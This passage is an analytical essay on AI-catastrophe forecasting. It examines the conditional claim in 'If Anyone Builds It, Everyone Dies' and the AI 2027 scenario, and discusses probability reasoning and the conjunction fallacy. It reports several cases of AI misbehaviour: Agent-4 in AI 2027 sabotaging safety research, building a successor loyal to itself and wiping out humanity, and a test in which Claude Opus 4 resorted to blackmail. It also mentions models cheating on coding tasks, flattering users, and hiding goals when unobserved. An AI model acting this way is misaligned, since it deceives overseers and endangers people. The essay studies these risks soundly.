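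The consequent is that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", with no "might" or "probably". Yudkowsky and Soares add that they don't mean this as hyperbole. Elsewhere on the site, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say that the title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". They compare it to warning a friend who is about to drink poison. They still call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone than that it keeps people alive.

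The thesis is best read as a claim that the probability of everyone dying, given the antecedent, is very high but below 1. On the Lewis-style reading from section 2, even a small chance of survival could make the "would" claim false, which is stricter than Yudkowsky and Soares intend. Scott Alexander, in his review on Astral Codex Ten, guesses that MIRI's overall probability of AI wiping out humanity is about 95 to 99%. If that is right, MIRI's probability given the antecedent must be roughly as high or higher, unless MIRI expects many deaths by other routes.

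The thesis leaves open whether or when anyone will build a superintelligence. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, separates it from two other claims in the book: that people may plausibly build a superintelligence with something like modern methods, and that governments should take dramatic action to stop this until better methods exist. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the title claim as an easy call, but Harms says it is not an easy call whether people will build a superintelligence soon.

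### The 2023 article

Yudkowsky had made nearly the same claim in TIME in March 2023, writing that if people build a superhumanly smart AI in anything like current circumstances, the most likely result is that everyone dies. He rejected the reading "maybe possibly some remote chance" and called this outcome "the obvious thing that would happen". "Obvious" is stronger than "most likely", because the most likely of several outcomes can have a probability of only 40%. He also accepted that people could in principle survive creating such a machine, with enough preparation and new scientific insights.

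Two days after publication, Yudkowsky restated the article as a conditional and said what people would have to do to prevent the outcome. He had proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres that broke it. He added that he didn't expect governments to adopt the proposal, and wrote, "I expect that we all die."

Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone will die combines the conditional "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" with the premise that nobody will stop the builders. That premise is about politics, so his arguments about how machines behave give it almost no support. Someone who expects governments to act can accept the conditional and reject the prediction.

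### Will a superintelligence want anything?

The conditional is true only if a superintelligence would pursue something that conflicts with human survival. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argues that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want anything. The book's example is a navigation system for a robotaxi. A list of turns that works in Toronto fails in Los Angeles, so developers train the system to map whatever city it is in and plan its own route. The book concludes that training an AI to succeed across many situations is training it to want things. The review replies that the system finds a way around a closed road for the same reason that a chess program defends its queen, because its design produces that output from that input. On this view, explaining the behavior doesn't require a desire.

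Yudkowsky and Soares can accept most of this. Kraus quotes them as willing to describe a chess engine as "wanting" to win because it defends its pieces and lays traps. If "want" describes only this kind of behavior, much as "goal" does in section 1, a machine that reliably works around obstacles could be dangerous when people are the obstacle. The definition of superintelligence also helps them because it includes planning and strategy, so a machine that only answers questions would not satisfy the antecedent.

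But a narrower form of the objection still holds. A chess engine that wants to win in this sense doesn't try to stop anyone from closing the program. To be a threat, a machine needs goals that extend beyond its task and last after the task is done, and the robotaxi example doesn't show that general skill comes with such goals. The reviewer later added a note that an Anthropic experiment suggests models may be starting to choose actions by their expected consequences, which he called a gesture toward a goal.

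### Does training fix a system's goals?

In an answer on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an AI might not adopt the goal its developers had in mind. They imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It may care about red barns, or it may instead like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. All of these preferences produce a red barn in training, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a much smarter machine with more options.

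Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce. When sperm banks gave men the chance to have hundreds of children, few were interested. In an informal online poll of more than 1,500 people, about half said they wouldn't pay a dollar to have one of their chromosomes put into a million babies, the genetic equivalent of 21,739 children. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll seriously, partly because the respondents were Yudkowsky's followers and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

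The barn example makes a sound point, and the CoinRun experiment in section 5 is a real case of it. But the book goes much further, claiming that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". This doesn't follow from the fact that many motives fit the training, just as counting reward functions didn't tell us what a trained agent will do. We also need to know how likely training is to produce each motive.

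Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's other statements are more cautious. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they "would guess" that current AIs are acquiring strange impulses, and find it "fairly likely" that a superintelligence would inherit messy goals from a stage with many shallow drives. They call this only one example of how things could go wrong. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that an AI's helpfulness today "probably isn't going to carry over". Premises like these can justify the conclusion that everyone would probably die if anyone built a superintelligence, but they are too weak to support the book's title, which leaves out the "probably".

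Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that evolution is the wrong comparison. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI models, directly adjusts all the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. They think a better comparison is a child who grows up in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral and predictably comes to agree. Kraus adds that no engineer could pause evolution, test its results and make changes.

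These differences weaken evolution as evidence that training must miss its target. They don't show that training will succeed, because the comparison with a child is also imperfect. Children are plausibly born with brains that dispose them to absorb the norms of people around them, and it is an open question whether training gives an AI anything similar. Harms also points out that human approval can be the wrong target. If slaveholders had trained an AI on their approval, it would have learned to argue for slavery. This is a good reason to distrust approval as a measure of goodness, but an AI that flatters its trainers is very different from one that kills them.

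### Do most goals leave no room for people?

The book argues that an AI with strange preferences might not let humans survive, because keeping people alive and flourishing is not the most efficient way to satisfy those preferences and because people might interfere. It illustrates this with Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, as Astral Codex Ten recounts it, a superintelligent Mink puts humans in cages and makes them chat all day. In a version with one complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills all the humans.

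Yudkowsky and Soares consider the simple version unrealistic and expect many complications. Still, the outcome in that version is terrible, but people survive, so "everyone dies" depends on the details of the goal as well as on the goal being wrong.

Whether everyone dies also depends on how hard the machine pursues its goal. A machine that tries to maximize something can always use more land and energy, but one with a limited aim, or with some concern for people, may leave them alone. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joseph Carlsmith thinks the worry about alien drives has "real force", but that developers don't need to build systems whose long-term goals we would be happy to see them pursue to the extreme. He finds the worry weaker for systems of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. Those systems aren't superintelligent, so his point matters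 for the book's conditional mainly because of what people could learn with their help.

### Can we predict the result without the moves?

You would lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, although you can't predict which moves he would make. The book relies on comparisons like this to answer people who demand to know exactly how an AI would kill everyone. This works as a reply to that demand, because if we could predict a superintelligence's every move, it would hardly be better at planning than we are.

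The prediction that Carlsen will win at chess is safe because we know a lot about chess. Carlsen wants to win, both sides start with the same pieces, and the rules don't change. Even he could lose if he started with too few pieces. Kraus points out that humanity would start with billions of people and perhaps billions of capable AI agents, and that intelligence isn't the same as power. Better security at biology laboratories and AI companies would also block some of the routes the AI takes in the book's fictional takeover.

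Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to steer the other AI agents either, so those agents wouldn't be on our side and might cooperate with each other and exclude us. This answer relies on their view about training. If developers can give most systems decent goals, the case that a single rogue AI would win also becomes much weaker.

### Does humanity get only one try?

The remaining step in the book's argument is that people couldn't correct their mistakes. Engineers can test their methods only on an AI that is too weak to kill everyone. Once an AI can kill everyone, it must never try, so the methods have to work the first time they are used on it.

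Barnett and colleagues reply that AIs will pass through many levels of power between being easy to shut down and being able to take over the world. They argue that some AIs will be like Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over, and that this will give people time to see problems and fix them. Kraus also finds no clear reason to expect a sharp divide between AIs that can take over and AIs that can't.

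A one-try problem doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, however. If AI gets a little more powerful every month, there can still be a first month in which a system could kill everyone. Gradual progress does make earlier tests more informative, because a method's success on a slightly weaker system last month is much better evidence than its success on a chatbot ten years ago. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Engineers learn a great deal from tests on Earth, but not everything, and some spacecraft have failed anyway.

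*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes it very hard to dismiss the claim that a superintelligence built with current methods might kill everyone. The stronger claim that it would kill everyone also requires that training produce goals far from the intended ones, that those goals be incompatible with human survival, and that safety work on earlier systems apply poorly to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares show that each of these is plausible, but not that it is nearly certain.

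### How reviewers restated the claim

According to Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines" and that these machines will inevitably kill everyone. The review also describes their plan to prevent this, in which governments would stop AI research, forbid people to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight, and destroy rogue data centres. They would not propose this plan if they thought the outcome was inevitable.

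The reading has some basis. Kraus quotes the book as saying that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", and reports several reasons for thinking so, including companies' plans and the profits they hope to make. Another *Book Review*, on GreaterWrong, shows that the quotation comes from the book's account of what MIRI was the first organised group to say. The most natural way to reconcile the quotation with the call for a ban is to read it as a default claim that somebody will build superintelligence unless people prevent them. Yudkowsky's personal prediction in 2023 was gloomier, but expecting something is different from thinking it inevitable. The Reason review's own headline is an unconditional prediction that criticism of the book can't establish.

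Other restatements change the claim less obviously. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) says the argument is that "the current trajectory to superintelligent AI will kill everyone". This replaces the condition with a path we are already on, and a reader could easily miss that we might leave it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) writes that losing control is the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI, which keeps the condition but allows exceptions. Adler, in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writes that failing to control superintelligence "could mean the death" of everyone. This changes both halves of the claim, since Yudkowsky and Soares wrote "will" and argue that a failure of control would follow from building superintelligence, rather than making it part of the condition.

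### A claim about the world or a level of confidence?

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and objected that its near-certainty is unwarranted. According to Harms, who wrote a long reply, the review estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. It multiplied five probabilities, each on the supposition that the earlier steps have gone badly:

| Step | Probability |
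|---|---|
| People build AI agents that could seize power | 90% |
| Ordinary training doesn't make them safe | 30% |
| Better alignment methods don't either | 30% |
| People don't shut them down after near misses | 40% |
| The AIs are able to defeat humanity | 80% |

Leaving out the 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent AI raises Bentham's Bulldog's estimate only to 2.9%. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about the conditional claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it, and all three can expect someone to build it.

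But 2.9% isn't quite his probability for the book's thesis, because the thesis concerns machines built with roughly the present understanding. Machines built with much better alignment methods arguably wouldn't meet that condition. If nobody develops such methods and his other figures stay the same, the probability is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 9.6%. If people also never shut the project down after a near miss, it is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. His beliefs therefore imply anything from 2.9% to 24%, depending on what the condition includes. Even 24% is far below what the book claims, mostly because he thinks ordinary training will probably work. Harms thinks that no existing AI is aligned, and that today's models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm.

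Harms also argues that people who call the book overconfident misunderstand it. He says its thesis is that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90% confident of this.

Whether everyone would die depends on machines and people, so showing that Yudkowsky is too sure of himself doesn't show that anyone would survive. Similarly, an engineer who says a bridge will collapse may be right even after checking only one bolt.

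The book is still open to the objection. Someone who flatly asserts "the bridge will collapse" invites other people to rely on that claim, and they can fairly ask whether the evidence makes a collapse likely. By Adams's thesis from section 2, how far we should accept "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is the probability that everyone dies given that somebody builds it. A person who puts this probability at 2.9%, or even 24%, disagrees with the book's central claim, not just its tone.

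Harms concedes much of this when he writes that a non-expert who reads the book and ends up as pessimistic as its authors is probably making an error. He says their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions without finding them. That experience may be good evidence for them, but readers can't check most of it.

In *The statement "IABIED" is true*, Kendiukhov (2025) separates three questions: whether the book's arguments are sound, whether its title is true, and whether its policy is right. This distinction is useful because a ban could be justified even if the probability that the title is true were well below 95%, as the expected-cost argument in section 3 implies. But he also claims that the title would still be true if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments were wrong, because people would have to solve many hard, independent problems at once.

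The Changing Lanes review describes the structure in nearly the opposite way. It argues that catastrophe requires every one of a series of conditions to hold, so the failure of any one would prevent it. Both descriptions are partly right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence has lasting goals of its own. If it does, people must solve five independent problems to avoid catastrophe, each with an 80% chance of success. Their chance of solving all five is about 33%, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.67, or about 34%. Adding more problems raises the risk towards 50% but never above it, because the problems matter only if the superintelligence has such goals.

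### Evidence before anyone builds it

Nobody can test the book's conditional claim directly without building a superintelligence, and if the book is right, no one would survive to record the result. Barnett and colleagues ask instead for predictions about weaker systems, and complain that the book's main chapter on misalignment relies on fictional stories rather than such predictions. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the related complaint that the thesis is about current techniques but the argument for it is "completely abstract".

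In their online material, Yudkowsky and Soares offer as evidence six kinds of behaviour in existing systems, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery by ChatGPT and antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok. They say these look just like what the theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are human failings, so the list fits a theory of human-like drives better.

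That reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because a superintelligence with the worst human motives could also kill everyone. The cases show that training sometimes produces behaviour developers didn't want, which supports the first part of the argument. But such behaviour is rare, so the cases give little support to the claim that a good outcome is vanishingly unlikely.

A stronger criticism is that no observation could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers trained them to act friendly, and they would do so whatever their real goals were. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office. That is possible, but they argue that without a specific reason to think so, we should assume the coworker is being kind.

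Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably treat bad behaviour as stronger evidence than good behaviour, but good behaviour is still some evidence. Suppose that in a certain kind of test, a model with dangerous goals misbehaves 10% of the time and a safe one 1% of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds that the model's goals are dangerous by 10, while one pass multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. A single pass is therefore weak evidence of safety, but about 24 passes in independent tests cancel one failure.

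The important word is "independent". Millions of polite conversations with a model that has no power may amount to little more than one test repeated millions of times. The book's worry is about what happens when a system becomes smarter and has new options, so the informative tests vary those conditions. Several results would count in favour of the conditional:

- Alignment methods that worked on weaker models repeatedly fail on stronger ones.
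- Models that behave well under supervision pursue something else when they believe nobody is watching and have a real opportunity.
- Developers train directly against an unwanted goal, and the model learns to hide the goal instead of losing it.

The strongest evidence against the book's argument would be researchers correctly predicting, from the training alone, how a new model will behave in unfamiliar situations where it has more power, and doing so through several large increases in ability. The argument would also be weaker if researchers could reliably find goals that colleagues had secretly trained into a model, since it depends partly on nobody knowing what a model's goals are.

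Yudkowsky and Soares could still say that the first system able to kill everyone will be different, but they would have to explain why methods that had kept working through every earlier change would fail at that one. If they had said nothing in advance about which results would change their minds, the charge of unfalsifiability would be fair.

Everyone could survive even if the book's thesis is true, because the thesis is conditional. Kraus asks what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence, and suggests that accidents or job losses may lead to regulation, or that people may use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. If regulation stops the builders, the condition is never met. If safety research succeeds, the builders may no longer have "anything remotely like" the present understanding of AI, which the condition also requires.

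This makes the vagueness of "remotely" a serious problem. If people build a superintelligence in 15 years and live, a defender could say that its builders must have understood AI much better than people did in 2025. To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to specify now which advances would make their claim no longer apply, such as being able to read a model's goals from its internal numbers. If somebody then built a superintelligence without those advances and people survived, that would be evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong.

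## AI 2027 and scenarios read as forecasts

The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't depend on when anybody builds a superintelligence. But *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts a date on nearly everything. It describes the arrival of superintelligence month by month in the present tense, as though it had already happened. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a successful competitive forecaster. Their research group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario in April 2025.

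In AI 2027, an invented American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models in early 2027. By September the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and secretly works against its makers. Researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage the work. Somebody leaks their memo on Agent-4 to the New York Times. A committee of company and government representatives then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival close behind and evidence that the AI Futures Project calls "speculative but frightening".

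AI 2027 then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and superintelligence exists by December 2027. In mid-2030, AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons and drones because people are in its way. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and humans stay in control.

AI 2027 states its conditions in the foreword and notes, so the story itself rarely uses "if" or "might". Quoting the story's 2030 attack without those conditions presents part of a supposition as a prediction.

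### What the authors claimed for it

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, makes some claims more strongly than others. The foreword to the online edition predicts outright that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. It presents the story as a "best guess" that aims for predictive accuracy, and as "one of many possible futures". In the PDF edition, Kokotajlo and colleagues find it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence "could" arrive by the end of the decade, and admit that much of the story is guesswork.

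In an interview on the podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026), Lifland said the team tried to write what they thought most likely on the main points, such as whether the systems would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved. They also had to fill in details they thought unlikely. For example, he recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AIs develop in the story.

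Lifland explained why AI 2027 doesn't always depict the most likely next event. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, there is a 67% chance that it happens at least once in three years. A writer who always picks the most likely event would leave it out every time, and the story would be too uneventful. Lifland thought that AI 2027 probably still had too few strange events, although adding them would have given critics more to attack.

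According to a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, the year in the title was the authors' modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the single most likely year, and their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of having arrived, were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians at the time *AI 2027* was published as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Those forecasts were for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

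The mode of a forecast can differ from its median. For example, someone might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the other 50% spread thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, and this person gives an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2027.

The date in AI 2027 also reflects when the scenario was written. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the writing began. By the time his median moved, Lifland said, changing the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

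AI 2027 has two endings, partly out of concern that a single one would convey too much confidence. The race ending was written first, as the one that seemed most plausible. The slowdown ending shows what success might look like from the same starting point, but AI 2027 doesn't recommend it as a plan. The endings amount to two conditionals, one for each way the committee could vote, and the story gives no probability for either vote.

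### "AI would end humanity in 2027"

When the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for human extinction. Inc's headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". This misstates the story in AI 2027, where humanity dies in 2030 and only in one of the endings. It also presents an estimate of the most likely year for AGI as a confident prediction of extinction.

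The AI Futures Project listed other errors in these reports. Some compared the old mode, 2027, with a new median, which exaggerates how much the authors changed their minds. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026. Measuring from 2027 instead adds about a year to the change. Several articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a date the model had calculated from Lifland's assumptions.

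Journalists share the blame with the authors, who chose the title and, as they admit, didn't report their medians very prominently. But the foreword described the story as one of many possible futures, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the real future would probably be quite different in many ways.

Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommends reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to convert readers to its authors' view of the world. In an interview with Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo rejected the comparison with fiction, saying he was trying to guess what would happen, not to entertain people or prove a point. However, the blogger Scott Alexander later rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo's reply explains what the authors intended, but a sincere guess can still persuade readers by being vivid, as a novel does.

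### Why detail lowers the probability

A scenario is true only if all of its steps happen, so it can't be more probable than its least probable step. Suppose a simplified version of the race ending has five steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 if the earlier ones have happened (the figures are invented):

| Step | Probability that every step so far happens |
|---|---|
| AI automates coding | 0.80 |
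| Superintelligence follows within a year | 0.64 |
| It is misaligned | 0.51 |
| The company keeps using it | 0.41 |
| It kills everyone | 0.33 |

Someone who finds each step likely should therefore think the whole story probably won't happen. Carlsmith multiplied probabilities in the same way. Every further detail lowers the probability. If there is a 50% chance that the AI would use biological weapons, the version in which it does has a probability of about 16%.

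But the improbability of a detailed story is a poor reason to dismiss its outcome. Every sufficiently detailed account of the future is improbable, including the one that turns out to be true. The probability that AI kills everyone is the total across all the ways it could happen, including those with other weapons, goals and dates, so a critic who shows that OpenBrain's story is improbable has shown little about that total.

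### Why detail makes a story more believable

In 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported experiments in which people judged a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events alone, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. The best-known example concerns Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. As Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) recount, 85% of respondents to one version thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

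The experiments on forecasts are more relevant here. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 undergraduates to estimate the chances of several events in 1983. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the rest estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

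Professionals made the same mistake that July, when 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, answered similar questions. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other group gave 0.47%, more than three times as high, to both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations.

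No one in these two experiments saw both versions, so no individual forecaster gave contradictory answers. Perhaps the first group hadn't thought of Poland and would have raised their estimate if someone had mentioned it. But in other experiments, people saw both versions and still made the error. In one, 58% of 115 students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%. This suggests that the apparent causal link between age and heart attacks produced many of the errors.

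Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is important for conditional claims in general. People find it more natural to judge how likely an effect E is given its cause C than how likely C and E are together. Without meaning to, they shift their estimate of P(C and E) up towards P(E|C), as though part of the condition had dropped out.

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Each group tended to rate the victory it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. Derek Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments of this kind and concluded that explaining or imagining an event generally increases people's confidence that it will happen. He thought this was because people have to treat the event as true for a while, which changes how they see the evidence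 afterwards.

Ramsey's advice in section 2 was to judge a conditional by supposing that its "if" is true, but doing so can also make the "if" seem more likely. A reader who spends an hour supposing that OpenBrain builds Agent-4 may become more confident that some company will build such a system, even if the hour provided no evidence for it. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose a scenario partly because it "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That feeling makes a scenario a good way to get people's attention, but it isn't evidence that the events will happen.

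Charles Gettys and colleagues (1973) found that when people had to use one uncertain conclusion to reach another, they tended to reason as if the most likely first conclusion were certain. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 50% if a system is misaligned and 2% if it isn't. Someone who thinks misalignment is 60% likely should put the chance of a takeover at about 31%, and someone who thinks it is 40% likely should put it at about 21%. If they each treat their best guess as certain, they will say 50% and 2%. Their modest disagreement about misalignment then becomes a large one about takeover, because both have dropped a condition. Nordmann complained of essentially the same shortcut in his essay on "if and then".

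### What a scenario is good for

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. If the forecasters in Istanbul had overlooked Poland, they had reason to raise their estimate for a breakdown in relations after reading the scenario. It is still a mistake to rate the detailed scenario as more probable than the outcome alone.

They also warned that scenarios favour outcomes reached through a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. This is a reason to be careful with AI 2027. A superintelligence carrying out its plan is easy to narrate, but a recession, a war, a chip shortage or an early accident could each stop events from reaching that point. The same applies to an optimistic story in which developers solve each safety problem just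 in time.

Writing a scenario can also expose an assumption that is easy to miss in an abstract argument. The AI Futures Project tried for some time to write a good ending that would still work if a pause of two or three months wasn't enough to make AI safe. Lifland said they had trouble making one realistic because it required so much cooperation between countries. That doesn't prove a longer pause is impossible, but it shows that people who rely on one need to explain how countries would cooperate that much. The AI Futures Project also invited critics to write their own scenario, branching off where they thought the original first went wrong. This identifies a disagreement more precisely than calling the scenario science fiction.

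To be testable, a scenario needs dated claims that others can check independently, preferably ones that people with other views would bet against. AI 2027 has some in its notes. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. It also helps to compare a scenario with other people's forecasts for the same period, such as the survey forecasts analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

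The claims about hidden motives are much harder to test. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that we can't grade whether a model was aligned until something goes seriously wrong. In the race ending, the AI cures diseases and keeps the peace until it attacks, so a peaceful 2029 would be consistent with both a coming takeover and a good outcome. Still, some of the story's earlier events would be visible, such as researchers catching a model sabotaging safety work. *AI 2027* could have estimated how likely these events were by particular dates.

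### Grading the story against reality

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on measurable quantities was going at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, for example, was surprisingly slow.

The figure depends on how one averages. The authors grouped their 15 predictions into categories and averaged those to get 58–66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central than what AI can do. That choice is reasonable, and it makes their own scenario look less accurate, but the higher figures would put actual progress closer to the scenario's schedule.

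The AI 2027 team judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. Some of these were easy, and the team says that one long passage was already true when the scenario was published. In one miss, AI 2027 put the top American company 3–9 months ahead of its competitors, when the actual lead was 0–2 months.

AI 2027 places superintelligence in December 2027, about 32 months after publication. If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, those 32 months become 49, which moves the date to roughly the middle of 2029. The authors thought the real date would be somewhat later, because they expected growth in computing power and the research workforce to slow.

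In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace in AI 2027, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. At that speed, the leading AI company would reach a milestone the group calls Automated Coder in mid-2027. At that point, the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group acknowledged that the scenario got some things wrong about mid-2026. China doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects into one national effort, and a survey the group used to track public concern about AI showed no increase.

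These grades are good evidence that AI 2027 was based on a sound understanding of near-term trends in AI, but much weaker evidence about takeover. Its two endings share the same history until late 2027, so no result so far could favour one over the other. AI 2027 also warned that its forecast became much less certain after 2026, when the story starts to depend on AI greatly accelerating AI research. Stretching the whole timetable by one factor assumes that this acceleration will still happen, but later.

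### A forecast with its "if" restored

The authors' dates have moved in both directions. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. The August update shortened their timelines slightly again. They felt somewhat more confident because three methods of estimating the date gave similar answers. The methods were based on the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people chose the assumptions for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

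The August update also corrected a more basic problem. The authors had never been very clear about whether they were forecasting when milestones would actually arrive or when they would arrive if nothing slowed development. Their supporting documents implied that they allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of them had assumed there would be none. They decided to make all future forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible.

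So for over a year, readers couldn't be sure whether the most widely discussed dates in the field were conditional. The difference can be large. Brendan Halstead, who worked on the update, gave Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 if nothing slows development down. If there is a 70% chance that nothing does, and a slowdown would cut the chance of arrival by then to 30% (both figures are invented), the unconditional probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 51%. The condition may well be false, since OpenAI has already paused some of its training over safety concerns, as section 3 described.

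### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning about a disaster can change how likely the disaster is. If engineers predict a flood and the town builds a dike, the flood never comes and the engineers look like alarmists. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that this creates a dilemma for climate scientists. If they predict only moderate warming because they expect governments to act, they may remove the pressure that makes governments act.

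In the race ending of the AI Futures Project's AI 2027, people who worry about AI safety have become "the butt of jokes" by 2028 after predicting disasters that didn't occur. The public in the story is wrong to relax, but real people should lower their confidence in forecasters whose predictions fail, unless there is evidence that the warnings helped prevent the disasters. Forecasters can also use "we prevented it" to excuse a bad forecast. Similarly, engineers' claim that their dike saved a town is credible if the river rose high enough to have flooded the town without it, or if a similar town downstream built nothing and flooded.

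A forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of the forecast. Suppose a disaster has a 60% probability if nobody predicts one, and that this probability falls by half a percentage point for every percentage point in the published forecast. Publishing 60% would lower the probability to 30%, so the forecast would be wrong. Publishing 40% would lower it to 40%, matching the forecast. A reader of the post on self-defeating predictions notes that at least one matching figure always exists if the probability changes smoothly with the published figure.

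The risk may not change smoothly with the published forecast. Suppose a government will pass a law only if the published risk is above 30%, and the risk is 50% without the law and 5% with it. Then no single published figure is correct, because any figure above 30% leads to the law and a risk of 5%, and any other figure leads to no law and a risk of 50%. The forecaster can still truthfully publish both conditional figures, 50% if no law is passed and 5% if one is. These remain accurate whatever the government does, and they also show how much the law would reduce the risk.

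Some of the disagreement about AI risk might also arise because experts' forecasts are conditional on different assumptions. One expert may estimate a high risk because they assume that nobody will respond to warning signs, while another estimates a low risk because they expect strict regulation. The philosopher Stefan Schubert calls the tendency to underestimate such responses sleepwalk bias. If both experts estimated the risk with and without regulation, they might find that they disagree mainly about politics.

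A forecast that begins "if no law is passed" can't be checked once the government passes the law. If forecasters also publish what they expect if the law is passed, one of the two forecasts will apply. They can also predict earlier and more frequent events, such as the number of serious incidents next year with and without the law, so that people have something to check before they know whether the disaster will happen.

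## Tests that supply the "if", and the incidents of 2026

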